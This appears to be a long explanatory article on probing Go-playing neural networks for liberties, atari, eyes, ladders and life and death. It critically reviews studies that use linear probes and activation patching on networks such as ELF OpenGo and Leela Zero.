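# Probing Go-playing neural networks for liberties, atari, eyes and life and death

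## Go terms, Go networks and what a probe measures

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a player can surround the opponent's stones and take them off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board wins. Since 2016 the strongest Go players have been programs built around neural networks, many of which learned by playing against themselves, starting with only the rules. People learn the game through concepts such as liberties, atari, eyes, and living and dead groups. Researchers use probing to look for these concepts inside a network. They run positions through the network, record the numbers that its layers produce, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether, for example, a group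 is alive.

How to interpret a probe's good predictions depends a lot on how hard the concept is to compute and whether the network's input already included it.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

A single corner position can introduce most of the terms. Go players name a point by a letter for its column and a number for its row, so A1 is the lower left corner and C2 is the third point on the second row. In this position, Black has stones on A2, B2, C2 and B1. They are connected along the lines of the board, so they form one chain, and White captures either all four or none. Diagonal contact does not connect stones.

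A chain's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. With nothing else on the board, this chain has six: A1, C1, A3, B3, C3 and D2. If White has stones at A3, B3, C3 and D2, two liberties remain, A1 and C1. Each liberty counts once, even if it touches several stones in the chain. Adding up the empty neighbours of each stone would wrongly give four, because A1 touches both A2 and B1, and C1 touches both B1 and C2.

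White captures the chain by occupying its last liberty. A chain with exactly one liberty left is in atari. Players also use "atari" for the move that reduces a chain to one liberty, and *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a paper on Go-playing language models, defines it that way. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, call a chain a group, and others call it a block. Most players reserve "group" for one or more chains that will live or die together, even if they do not yet touch.

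In a ko, a stone that has just captured a single stone is itself in atari, so the opponent could take it straight back and the captures could repeat forever. The simplest rule against this, as described in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), forbids a move that would recreate the position from the player's own previous turn. Stricter versions forbid recreating any earlier position. Because of ko, the stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal, so a network also needs either some history or a marker on the forbidden point.

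In the corner position, A1 is an eye, an empty space that the group encloses. While C1 is open, White gains nothing by playing at A1, because the stone would have no liberties and capture nothing. But once White safely holds C1, A1 is the chain's last liberty, and White can capture the whole chain by playing there. One eye is therefore not enough to keep a group alive. If D1 and D2 were also black, C1 would be a second eye. Even after filling every outside liberty, White would still have to fill both A1 and C1 and could not play either one first, so the group would be permanently alive.

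A group is alive if its owner can keep it even when the opponent moves first, and dead if the opponent can capture it even when the owner moves first. It is unsettled if its fate depends on who moves first. Players rarely capture a dead group, so it can stay on the board with many liberties until the end of the game, when it counts for the opponent.

### From counting to reading

A program can count a chain's liberties with a simple search that doesn't look ahead at future moves. It starts at one stone, follows adjacent stones of the same colour until it has found the whole chain, and lists the distinct empty points next to those stones. A chain is in atari when it has exactly one liberty. The only difficulty is that a chain can stretch across half the board, which matters for a network whose layers each pass information only a short distance.

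Eyes are harder to identify. If D2 in the corner example is white again and Black plays D1, C1 has black stones on all its sides and looks like an eye, but it is what players call a false eye. The stone on D1 connects to the other black stones only through C1, so White can play E1 to put D1 in atari, and Black can then save it only by filling C1. Larger enclosed spaces are also difficult because the same space can yield one eye or two, depending on who plays first inside it.

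Counting the liberties that matter in a fight also requires some reading ahead. The black chain in the corner has two literal liberties, but White needs three moves to capture it. White cannot start at A1, for the reason already given. If White starts at C1, that stone has only one liberty, D1, and Black captures it by playing there. White therefore has to play D1 first, then C1, then A1. Strong players would say that the group has three fighting liberties, which is the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture it. Players compare this number when two surrounded groups race to capture each other.

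Fighting liberties have no rigorous definition. The count can differ with the objective, because a preparatory move may be necessary against one opposing group and irrelevant against another, and a ko can make any whole number wrong. For a network trained to win, something like fighting liberties is still more useful to track than the literal count. In the corner position, for example, the textbook label would be two, but the useful number is three. A probe for literal liberties could therefore do badly on a network that handles liberties very well.

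Some life-and-death questions can be settled without lookahead. A group is unconditionally alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. The two-eyed group above is an example, and an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 can prove such cases. Many living groups in real games are not unconditionally alive. They live only because their owner will answer the opponent's attacks correctly, so proving that they are alive requires working through those attacks.

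Solving a life-and-death problem by search can involve examining hundreds of thousands of positions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a neural-network-guided solver on 106 problems from a reference book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The solver had five minutes per problem, in which it typically examined about 200,000 positions. The plainer version solved 68 problems, and the version that stored and reused winning local patterns solved 83. One problem that starts with only three black stones, and is easy for experienced players, took 184,990 search nodes without pattern reuse and 90,649 with it. Across the examples described in detail in the paper, the number of search nodes ranges from about 12,500 to more than 520,000.

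Two other results in that study bear on what anyone should expect of a network. In one problem the book gives a single correct first move, and the solver found a second one that also works. Even the reference answer was incomplete, which makes trustworthy life-and-death labels a problem in their own right. In another, the region that the solver's proof relied on stretched into parts of the board that the book's diagram does not show. A group's status can depend on stones some way off. (The extreme case is the ladder, a chase of repeated ataris running diagonally across the board, which a single distant stone can decide.)

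### Inside a Go network

Most of the networks that researchers have probed descend from AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network's input is a stack of 17 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid of ones and zeros. One plane marks the current player's stones, another marks the opponent's, and 14 more hold the same information for the seven preceding turns. The last plane shows whose turn it is.

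The body of the network turns these planes into 256 new ones, called channels, and then transforms them repeatedly. Each channel has one number at every point of the board, and these numbers are no longer binary. The basic operation is a 3 by 3 convolution. To compute a channel's value at a point, the layer takes the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours in all 256 channels, 2,304 numbers in total, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. It uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so the network can detect the same pattern in different places.

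Convolutions come in pairs, and each pair forms a residual block. If x is what enters the block and F(x) is what the two convolutions compute from it, the block passes on

x′ = max(0, x + F(x)).

The addition of x is the skip connection. It lets information from an early layer pass through later layers largely unchanged, which matters when asking where in a network a concept is represented. AlphaGo Zero had two versions, with 19 or 39 of these blocks after the first convolution.

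At the end the network splits into two heads. The policy head gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every point plus the pass. The value head gives a single number between −1 and 1, a forecast of who will win. Training pulls the two heads towards two targets, and the quantity it minimises is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the forecast and z the actual result, p the network's move probabilities and π those that came out of a search, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. Liberties and eyes appear nowhere in it. If the network counts liberties, it does so because counting helped to predict moves and winners.

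In play, a search sits on top of the network. The program grows a tree of possible continuations, and at each step down the tree it picks the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Q is the average forecast over the positions searched so far after that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already chosen it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all available moves. The search therefore tries both moves that look good and moves it has rarely visited. When the search ends, the program plays the move it visited most.

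Search makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the large AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played the move the policy head rated highest, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. The bare network was still close in strength to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A probe examines only the bare network, so the full program, given enough visits, may correctly play a position that the network misjudges.

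*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, an open-source program that keeps this design but changes some of the parts. Two or three of its blocks use global pooling, which takes the mean and maximum of some channels over the entire board and feeds the results back to every point, so that distant information does not have to travel step by step. KataGo also has an ownership output, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Since the points under a dead group end up with the opponent, KataGo, unlike AlphaGo Zero, is trained to predict something very close to the life-and-death status of each point.

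### Which networks receive liberty counts

The first AlphaGo's policy network received many hand-engineered features as input. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists its 48 input planes. Eight encode the number of liberties of the chain at each point, from one up to eight or more. Another eight give the liberties a chain would have after a move there, eight the number of opposing stones the move would capture, eight the number of the player's own stones it would put in atari, and two the outcome of ladders. Together these features fill 34 of the 48 planes, although DeepMind (2017), announcing AlphaGo Zero, wrote that earlier versions had included "a small number of hand-engineered features".

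| Network | Input planes | Liberties in the input | Other tactical information in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016), policy network | 48 | 1 to 8 or more, now and after a move | captures, self-atari, ladders |
| Clark and Storkey's seven-plane design | 7 | 1, 2, 3 or more | ko |
| KataGo, as of the 2020 paper | 18 | 1, 2, 3 | ladders, unconditionally alive areas, ko |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 | none | none |
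| ELF OpenGo | 17 | none | none |
| Leela Zero | 18 | none | none |

ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are open reimplementations of the AlphaGo Zero approach. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained ELF OpenGo at Facebook on 2,000 graphics processors, and volunteers trained Leela Zero on their own machines. Both networks take as input the stones, recent history and whose turn it is, so they must compute any information they hold about liberties. Leela Zero's eighteenth input plane only corrects a small asymmetry between Black and White at the edge of the board.

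Detecting atari with a probe shows very little about what a network computes if its input already marks stones in atari. In Clark and Storkey's design, one input plane marks the current player's stones that have exactly one liberty, and another does the same for the opponent's. A classifier can tell whether any chain on the board is in atari by checking whether either plane contains a one. A probe could do this on the raw input, and because later layers can preserve their input, a high score at layer ten may mean only that this information was still there. Leela Zero's input has no liberty planes, so if a probe scored as well there, some layer must have gathered information about the empty points around a chain.

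A comparison in the AlphaGo paper suggests that networks can replace much of this information themselves. Silver and colleagues trained versions of the policy network on fewer input planes. With 12 planes, covering the stones and how long ago each was played, the network matched the expert's move in 54.7% of test positions. Adding the eight liberty planes did not change that figure, but it raised the share of games won against the full 48-plane network, with neither side using search, from 30% to 38%. These results don't distinguish between two explanations. The smaller network may have computed its own liberty count, which was usually good enough but failed in occasional positions where the count decides the game, or predicting human moves may rarely require an exact count.

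Receiving liberties as input does not get a network very far with harder concepts such as life and death either. Tian and Zhu gave their network, Darkforest, planes for chains with one, two, and three or more liberties. Without search it reached a solid amateur level, but they report that it "might not get the local basic life/death situations right". When it lost, it had usually failed to make two eyes or had let a large group die in a capturing race. Whether a network has learned life and death is therefore an open question even if it receives liberty planes. KataGo needs some care here because it also receives the unconditionally alive areas as input and trains on ownership.

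### Probes and their scores

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, use the standard form of a linear probe, which is a logistic regression. Take a position, run it through the network, and write h for the list of activations in one layer. The probe's estimate that the concept is present is

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

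A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that p is high on positions with the concept and low on the others, while the network stays frozen. Tomlin and colleagues fit a separate probe to each layer and another to the raw board. The raw-board probe is the baseline to look for in any probing result. If it scores as well as the probe on layer ten, the network has added nothing by that layer that a linear probe can detect.

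A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, for instance

p = σ(v · max(0, Wh + a) + b),

with a matrix of weights W and a second layer v. It can find things a linear probe misses. Suppose that a layer stored the liberty count of a chain as a single number. A linear probe could pick out chains in atari, because one is the smallest count a chain on the board can have and a single threshold separates it from the rest. It could not pick out chains with exactly two liberties, which have smaller counts on one side and larger counts on the other. A nonlinear probe could.

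The extra power makes a nonlinear probe's success harder to interpret. Liberties are a function of the stones, so a large enough nonlinear probe given a layer's activations for the whole board could learn to count them itself. Its success would then show only that the layer still encodes where the stones are. A linear probe's success is more informative because the probe can compute less on its own. Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information the probe finds, as Tomlin and colleagues note about their own method.

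Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positions with an eye score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, the position with the eye scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If one position in twenty contains a ladder, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. Even with a high AUC, a probe for a rare concept can produce more false alarms than hits.

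Two quite different designs are called probes, and they differ in what their answers describe. A whole-board probe reads every channel at every point and gives one answer for the position, such as whether there is an atari anywhere. In a network with 256 channels, it reads 256 × 361, or 92,416, activations, each with its own weight. With so many weights, the probe can easily learn features that merely accompany the concept. For example, ataris are more common once fighting has started, so a probe that had only learned to recognise a crowded board would beat chance. The whole-board answer also does not identify which chain is in atari.

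A per-point probe reads only the 256 activations at one intersection, applies the same weights at every intersection, and gives 361 answers. KataGo's ownership output has the same shape, while its forecast of the winner resembles a whole-board probe. If a per-point probe can tell from the activations at A2 that the chain there has two liberties, the network must already have carried information about C1 to A2. A per-chain probe averages the activations over all the stones in a chain and then classifies the average. It gives one answer for each chain, which matches the way players talk. But the averaging does some of the combining that a per-point probe leaves to the network. Even if each stone's activations described only its own surroundings, the average would combine them along the chain, and in the corner position it would include A1 and C1 twice each.

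## Predicting eyes, ladders and the word "atari" from two Go networks

Tomlin and colleagues trained whole-board linear probes on two very different Go networks. Some labels came from rules applied to the stones, such as whether the board contains an eye. Others came from reviewers' comments, such as whether the comment on a position contains the word "eye". The probes predicted the rule-based labels much better than the words, and did so from earlier layers. Tomlin and colleagues concluded that later layers hold more abstract concepts, but whether this is right depends mostly on what the labels measure.

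### Games, comments and networks

The games came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a review service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Players submitted their games, and stronger volunteers, from amateurs to professionals, commented on them move by move. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 reviews and used the 9,524 that covered games on full-size boards. These contain 458,182 comments, about 48 per game, with a median length of 14 words.

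They labelled the positions using the 30 terms from an online Go dictionary that appear most often in the comments. A position is a positive example for "atari" if its comment contains that word, and a negative example otherwise. They also chose 60 control words. Half are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the", "white" and "good", and the other half are about as common as the Go terms, such as "almost", "hope" and "defending". If a probe predicted "almost" as well as it predicted "atari", its success with "atari" would have little to do with Go.

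The weaker network was an imitation network, trained on 228,000 games to predict human moves. It followed Clark and Storkey's design and reached 1 kyu on the Online Go Server, the level of a strong club player. The stronger network, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play and won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The study's code repository, AndreHe02's *go-probe*, specifies the ELF OpenGo weights labelled v2. PyTorch's *Releases* page lists that network as having 256 channels and 20 blocks.

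Tomlin and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation. They split the examples into ten parts, trained the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They averaged the ten AUCs for each layer and reported the best layer's average.

This best-layer rule hides how far the network improved on the raw-board baseline. It also raises scores slightly, because with many layers to choose from, one will usually do a little better by luck.

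How the examples were divided could matter more. Two comments on the same game often describe positions only a few stones apart. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe with 92,416 weights could partly identify the game and predict words its reviewer often uses, such as "thickness". Keeping all the comments on a game in the same fold would prevent this, but Tomlin and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

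### What the rules count as an eye or a ladder

The rule counts as an eye any connected set of empty points that stones of one colour completely surround, with no opposing stones inside. The false eye at C1 in the earlier corner example counts, because black stones occupy all the points next to it. A large enclosed territory counts as only one eye, although its owner could often make two there. Tomlin and colleagues point out that the rule also misses eye spaces containing dead opposing stones. A high score therefore shows that a probe can easily detect enclosed empty space, but it doesn't show whether the network distinguishes real eyes from false ones, a difference that often decides whether a group lives.

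The ladder rule marks a point if it is the last liberty of one of the player's own chains and playing there would leave that chain with exactly two liberties. It excludes trivial cases at the edge of the board. Tomlin and colleagues label the start or continuation of a ladder because players can usually see who will win the ladder and seldom play it out. The rule does not check the ladder's path or who wins. Every position with the ladder label contains a chain in atari, so this label is the closest the study comes to testing liberty counting.

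The other two rules are simpler. A wall is an unbroken row or column of at least four stones of one colour. A cut is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two separate groups on the next turn, as long as the cutting stone would have at least two liberties.

Averaged over the four patterns, the AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. Ladders had by far the lowest scores. The high average is less surprising because most of these patterns are small. A one-point eye and its neighbours fit inside a single 3 by 3 convolution, and a wall, which is a row of four stones, fits inside the 5 by 5 area that two successive convolutions cover. A linear probe on the raw board cannot detect a wall reliably, because it adds up each stone's contribution regardless of where the other stones are. After one or two convolutions, a channel can mark each place where four stones line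 up, and the probe only has to sum that channel.

Eyes and walls also become more common as the board fills, so part of the score may come from recognising a crowded board, though the averages do not show how much.

### Which words the probes could predict

The probes did much worse with words. Across the 30 Go terms, the average AUC was 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. The scores vary a great deal from term to term:

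| Term in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | attack on a stone approaching a corner |
| joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | standard local sequence of moves |
| fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | the opening |
| ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | repeated capture |
| wall | 0.70 | 0.74 | unbroken line of stones |
| atari | 0.69 | 0.73 | chain down to its last liberty |
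| eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | space that a group encloses |
| cut | 0.64 | 0.65 | move that separates two groups |
| alive | 0.63 | 0.67 | safe from capture |
| life | 0.62 | 0.63 | safety from capture |
| me | 0.60 | 0.62 | Japanese word for an eye |
| up | 0.56 | 0.58 | towards the centre |

The Go terms were more predictable than the control words, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). They were also more predictable from the imitation network than from an untrained copy with random weights (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). The scores therefore reflect something about Go, and training made that information easier to read, at least from the imitation network. Neither p-value measures the size of the differences.

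Some of that information may be the number of stones on the board. Pincers, joseki and fuseki, which are among the best-predicted terms, belong mainly to the opening, when the board is nearly empty. A linear probe can count stones even on the raw board, so it can rank positions by how likely a reviewer is to be discussing the opening, even if it can't recognise a pincer. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as well as "joseki", although it describes no particular arrangement of stones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words accompany certain Go concepts. Whatever the reason, a word can score highly without naming something the network represents.

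"Eye" and "me" can refer to the same thing on the board, but "me" scores 0.07 lower than "eye" on the imitation network and 0.11 lower on ELF OpenGo. This is probably because "me" is also an English pronoun. The wording of the comments can therefore change a score by more than the choice of network usually does.

The choice of network made very little difference. The two sets of word scores have a correlation of 0.97, and their averages differ by 0.02, even though one network played like a good amateur and the other beat professionals. The scores seem to depend mainly on how consistently reviewers use each word. If they measured how well a network understands eyes or living groups, the gap in playing strength should have produced a larger difference.

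### The word "atari" and chains in atari

The imitation network's input shows how far apart the word and the state can be, because two of its planes already mark the stones in atari. Let s be the number of ones in these two planes together. A linear probe on the raw board could then be

p = σ(20s − 10).

If no chain is in atari, s is 0 and p is about 0.00005. If any chain is in atari, s is at least 1 and p is at least 0.99995. This probe therefore has an AUC of exactly 1 for detecting whether any chain on the board is in atari, before the network has computed anything.

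The imitation network's best score for the word "atari" was only 0.69, even though its input contains all the information needed to detect an atari. The comments are a poor record of which positions contain one. As Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge, reviewers often don't mention ataris and eyes that both players can see, and they also write about things that never happened in the game. A comment such as "White should have played atari" makes a position a positive example even if every chain has plenty of liberties.

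Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of the comments containing "atari" belong to positions with a chain in atari, and so do 40% of the other comments. A detector that was always right about the board would have an AUC against the word of

½ + (0.80 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.70.

A score of about 0.7 could therefore come from perfect information about atari, or from much poorer information combined with a good sense of when fights tend to happen.

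ELF OpenGo scored higher on "atari", at 0.73, although its input has no liberty planes. Tomlin and colleagues mention the networks' different inputs and playing strengths as possible reasons, but their experiment cannot separate the two. ELF OpenGo may have an advantage because its input includes earlier positions, which reveal the latest move. That would help if reviewers mainly write "atari" about a move that has just created one. The same advantage may explain the gap on "ko". The imitation network's ko plane marks only a point where the player is currently forbidden to move, and Clark and Storkey found such a point at just 2.4% of moves in their professional games. A ko fight can last much longer than a single ban, and ELF OpenGo's history planes show its repeated captures.

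Tomlin and colleagues did not compute labels for atari, although the rule would be simpler than the one for ladders. They had no labels for liberty counts either, and "liberty" is not among their 30 terms. The terms do include "alive" and "life", but the label does not show which group the reviewer meant, and a middle-game board may have a dozen groups. They offer one anecdote about playing mistakes, that the imitation network often misplayed ladders, which fits its lower probe score for ladders. They leave it to future work to test whether probes can predict such behaviour.

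### Do later layers hold more abstract concepts?

In both networks, the rule-based patterns were easiest to predict from early layers, while scores for most of the Go terms peaked in the middle to late layers. In ELF OpenGo, these scores tended to fall again in the final layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks build up from simple patterns to abstractions like those in human commentary.

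The comparison changes two things at once. The patterns are mostly simple and their labels come from exact rules, while the terms include vaguer ideas and their labels come from noisy comments. Eyes, cuts and walls appear on both lists, so they allow a partial check. As patterns, these three must average more than 0.96 on the imitation network and more than 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, since ladders lower both overall averages. As words, they average 0.67 and 0.71. An eye is no more abstract when a reviewer mentions it, so the large gap in scores has to come from the labels. The gap between layers could come from the labels too.

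Comments also depend on what interests the reviewer, usually the move just played or a better one. The later layers of a policy network are close to the output, so they need to hold information about which moves are promising. A probe could predict "pincer" from a late layer because the network is about to give a pincer a high probability. The probe would then be detecting real information about candidate moves, but the network need not have a general concept that matches the human term.

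Game phase is a less complete explanation. For words that become steadily more or less common during a game, it would not explain any gain from later layers, because a linear probe can already count stones on the raw board. But reviewers may use some words, such as "invasion", mostly in the middle game. A linear probe that has only a stone count cannot pick out the middle of the range, for the same reason that it cannot pick out chains with exactly two liberties. A later layer could make such words easier to predict just by encoding the game phase in a more convenient form.

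The position of a peak can also exaggerate a small difference. A pattern that reaches 0.98 in an early layer has almost no room to improve, and even a slight decline afterwards makes it an "early" concept. The results support the conclusion that the middle and late layers make it easier to predict what a reviewer will discuss, which is more modest than what Tomlin and colleagues conclude. Testing their stronger claim would require computed labels for both easy and hard concepts, such as atari and the life or death of a group, to see whether the hard ones still peak later.

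### Later work with computed labels

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* returned to the Teaching Ladder reviews in 2026 and added rule-based labels for atari and other terms. It used these to fine-tune LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words, and then tested the model on 1,000 pairs of positions built from professional games. The positions in each pair differ only in the location of one stone, but the same move creates an atari in one and not in the other. The model classified the move correctly in both positions for just 14.6% of the pairs, and called it an atari in both for 58.1%. For moves that put a single chain in atari, accuracy fell from 69.8% for two-stone chains to 58.0% for chains of five or more stones.

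That experiment examined the model's answers and not its activations, so the activations might encode the correct liberty count even when the model doesn't use it. The pairs would be very good for testing a probe. Both boards in a pair have the same number of stones in nearly the same arrangement, so a probe could not get them right by recognising the phase of the game or a crowded board.

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) probed a network directly for liberties, eyes and the status of groups. They trained a GPT-style model, which treats the board as a sequence of symbols, to predict moves in life-and-death problems without giving it the rules. They reported finding internal structure corresponding to all three concepts, and altered the internal representations to measure the effect on the predicted moves. The model scored 94.7% on the correctness of its move sequences and 92.1% on the validity of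 the outcomes. These figures measure its solutions, not the accuracy of the probes, so they are not comparable with the AUCs above. The problems are also local, while a network playing a full game has to identify which of many groups is in danger.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested full-board networks on whether the defender in a ladder can escape, a harder property than Tomlin and colleagues' ladder rule. It compared two ten-block networks, each trained to imitate a million games by strong amateurs. One used only residual blocks, and the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks, in which every point can draw directly on information from every other point.

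Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a new output for each on about 1.66 million ladders from human games. Half of the ladders in their dataset end in escape and half in capture. The target was 1 for escape and −1 for capture, and an answer between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong. On 166,500 separate test ladders, the residual network got 59.15% right and the network with transformer blocks got 80.01% right.

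The 59.15% figure is hard to interpret because of how uncertain answers were counted. If the residual network always gave a definite answer, it did only a little better than a coin toss. If it was uncertain about 30% of the ladders, it was right on about 84% of the rest. Ju and colleagues do not report how often the output was uncertain.

They argue that the new output could not recognise ladders unless the frozen network had learned something about them. That argument needs a baseline, such as the same output trained on the raw board or on an untrained network, because the new output may have learned part of the task itself. The comparison between the two networks is more reliable, since both had the same training and the same test. It indicates that the outcome of a ladder was easier to extract from the network with transformer blocks. Because they attached the new output only at the end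 of each network, the scores do not show which layers computed the ladder's outcome or whether the network used it when choosing a move.

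## How Leela Zero decides whether a ladder works

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) tested which layers of Leela Zero work out a ladder and whether the network uses the result, two questions that Ju and colleagues' ladder scores leave open. Du replaced selected activations in the network and measured how the probability of the ladder move changed. Most of the change came from a single channel in the first five blocks, though it is less clear what that channel represents.

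The network was the most capable version of Leela Zero, with 40 blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. Du did not use KataGo because its input already includes ladder information.

### The chase and the stone that breaks it

Suppose White has stones at E4, E5 and F3, and Black has one at F4. Black's stone has two liberties, F5 and G4. White plays G4, which is atari, and Black runs to F5. The black chain has liberties at F6 and G5. White plays F6, Black runs to G5, White plays H5, and so on. Each black move gives the chain two liberties, and White's reply cuts it back to one. White has to give atari from the correct side every time. If White played G5 instead of F6, Black could play F6 and have three liberties, which would end the chase.

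The chain zigzags towards the upper right. If nothing is in the way, it runs out of room at the edge of the board and White captures all of it. A ladder breaker is a defending stone in the chain's path. With a black stone at Q16, for example, Black's 21st running move, at Q15, connects the chain to that stone and gives it four liberties. White can no longer give atari and is left with a long string of weak stones. Starting this ladder is therefore a serious mistake for White, although the reason only shows up 42 moves later. People can check it quickly by following the diagonal, because nearly every move is forced.

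In a March 2020 Go forum post, *How LZ reads out ladders*, the amateur player xela gave seven Leela Zero networks one position where this ladder works and another where it fails. The table shows the probability that each policy head assigned to G4, the move that starts the ladder.

| Leela Zero network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
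| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The six smaller networks hardly distinguish the two boards, and five of them slightly prefer the ladder that fails. Even with a search of 2,000 playouts (roughly, visits), the middle three networks (116, 157 and 173) each used more than 1,800 on the bad move and chose it. Network 116 gave Black's escape a probability of only 6%, followed the ladder for a few steps, estimated White's chance of winning at 79% and searched no further. The three smallest networks chose other moves.

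One pair of boards is weak evidence, and these two also differ in three of the corners. Another player in xela's thread pointed out that the 40-block network might only have learned that black stones in the upper right are good for Black in a ladder from the lower left. He suggested sliding those stones sideways one point at a time to see whether the network's output changed when they stopped breaking the ladder. The networks also trained for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't show that size alone made the difference.

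Du's dataset is more systematic. It has 50 pairs of boards with the attacker to move. Both boards in a pair have the same ladder, but only one has a breaker. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary. The average natural log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

These figures describe the network close to its best. Du used only two starting lengths because Leela Zero handled shorter and longer ladders much worse. Du's explanation is that players rarely play ladders out, so long ones were rare in the training games. Similarly, xela found that during search, even networks that gave the first escaping move a probability of about 1% often ranked further running as their top choice once the chase had begun. xela guessed that strong networks don't run from ladders that work, so a chain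 already running in a self-play game usually gets away.

Later networks still made ladder mistakes in more complicated positions. Dave Sigaty, replying to xela, had network 266 start the working ladder and then answered with a black ladder breaker at P15. The network's preferred reply did not make the ladder work again. After 1.3 million playouts, the search had tried Black's escape against that reply only three times. When Sigaty played the escape himself, the estimate of White's winning chances dropped within 2,000 playouts.

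### Activation patching

The paired boards show that a breaker changes the output. To find where in the network the change comes from, Du used activation patching:

1. Run the board with the breaker through the network and save the activations.
2. Run the board without the breaker and note the log probability of the ladder move.
3. Run the board without the breaker again, but overwrite one chosen part, say one channel in one layer, with the values saved in step 1. Everything after that part is computed as usual.
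4. Compare the new log probability of the ladder move with the two original ones.

The score is

recovery = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without),

where each L is a log probability of the ladder move. If the patch changes nothing, recovery is 0%. If the network now treats the ladder as it does when the breaker is there, recovery is 100%.

Take a board pair with exactly the average values, −0.925 and −3.375, and suppose that a patch brings the log probability down to −2.15. Then

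recovery = (−2.15 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925) = (−1.225) / (−2.45) = 50%.

The probability of the ladder move has fallen from 39.7% to about 11.6%, which is well past halfway to 3.4%. The score is halfway only on the logarithmic scale.

A high recovery is more informative when the patch is small. Overwriting all 256 channels after any block always gives 100%, because everything later then depends on the board with the breaker. Recoveries for different patches need not add up to 100%, since two parts can carry the same information or have opposite effects. A commenter on Du's post similarly pointed out that a part with 100% recovery need not be the only one that matters.

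Patching can show that the network uses the information in a channel, which a probe cannot. If overwriting the channel changes the move probabilities, some later computation must depend on it, at least on these boards.

### One channel in the first five layers

Du numbers the blocks as layers 0 to 39. Overwriting channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 gave a recovery of 79.9%, while the next best channel, 244, gave 15.7% over the same layers. On a pair with the average values, patching channel 118 would cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, while patching channel 244 would cut it to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, or one in 256 of the activations in those layers.

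Channel 118 acts on the move through later layers. Du established this with path patching, a version of the method that changes what one component passes along a particular route and leaves the other routes alone. To separate the routes in Leela Zero, Du rewrote each block's output, max(0, x + F(x)), as

x + G(x), where G(x) = max(0, x + F(x)) − x.

The activations that reach the policy head are then a sum of contributions, one from the first convolution and one from each block. Du could replace a single block's contribution to that sum without changing what the other blocks received. Layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect, and the effect grew towards the end of the network. When Du also counted the routes through later layers, the first five or so layers had a very large effect. A few late layers instead made the network less confident in the ladder move when there was no breaker.

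The breaker's influence reaches channel 118 about as early as it could. Information can move at most two points per block in any direction, one for each convolution. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and by layer 4 channel 118 looks very different with and without it. Longer ladders need more than five layers. In xela's position, Q16 is twelve rows above G4. The first convolution and five blocks can carry information only eleven rows, so the activations at G4 can't depend on that breaker until layer 5.

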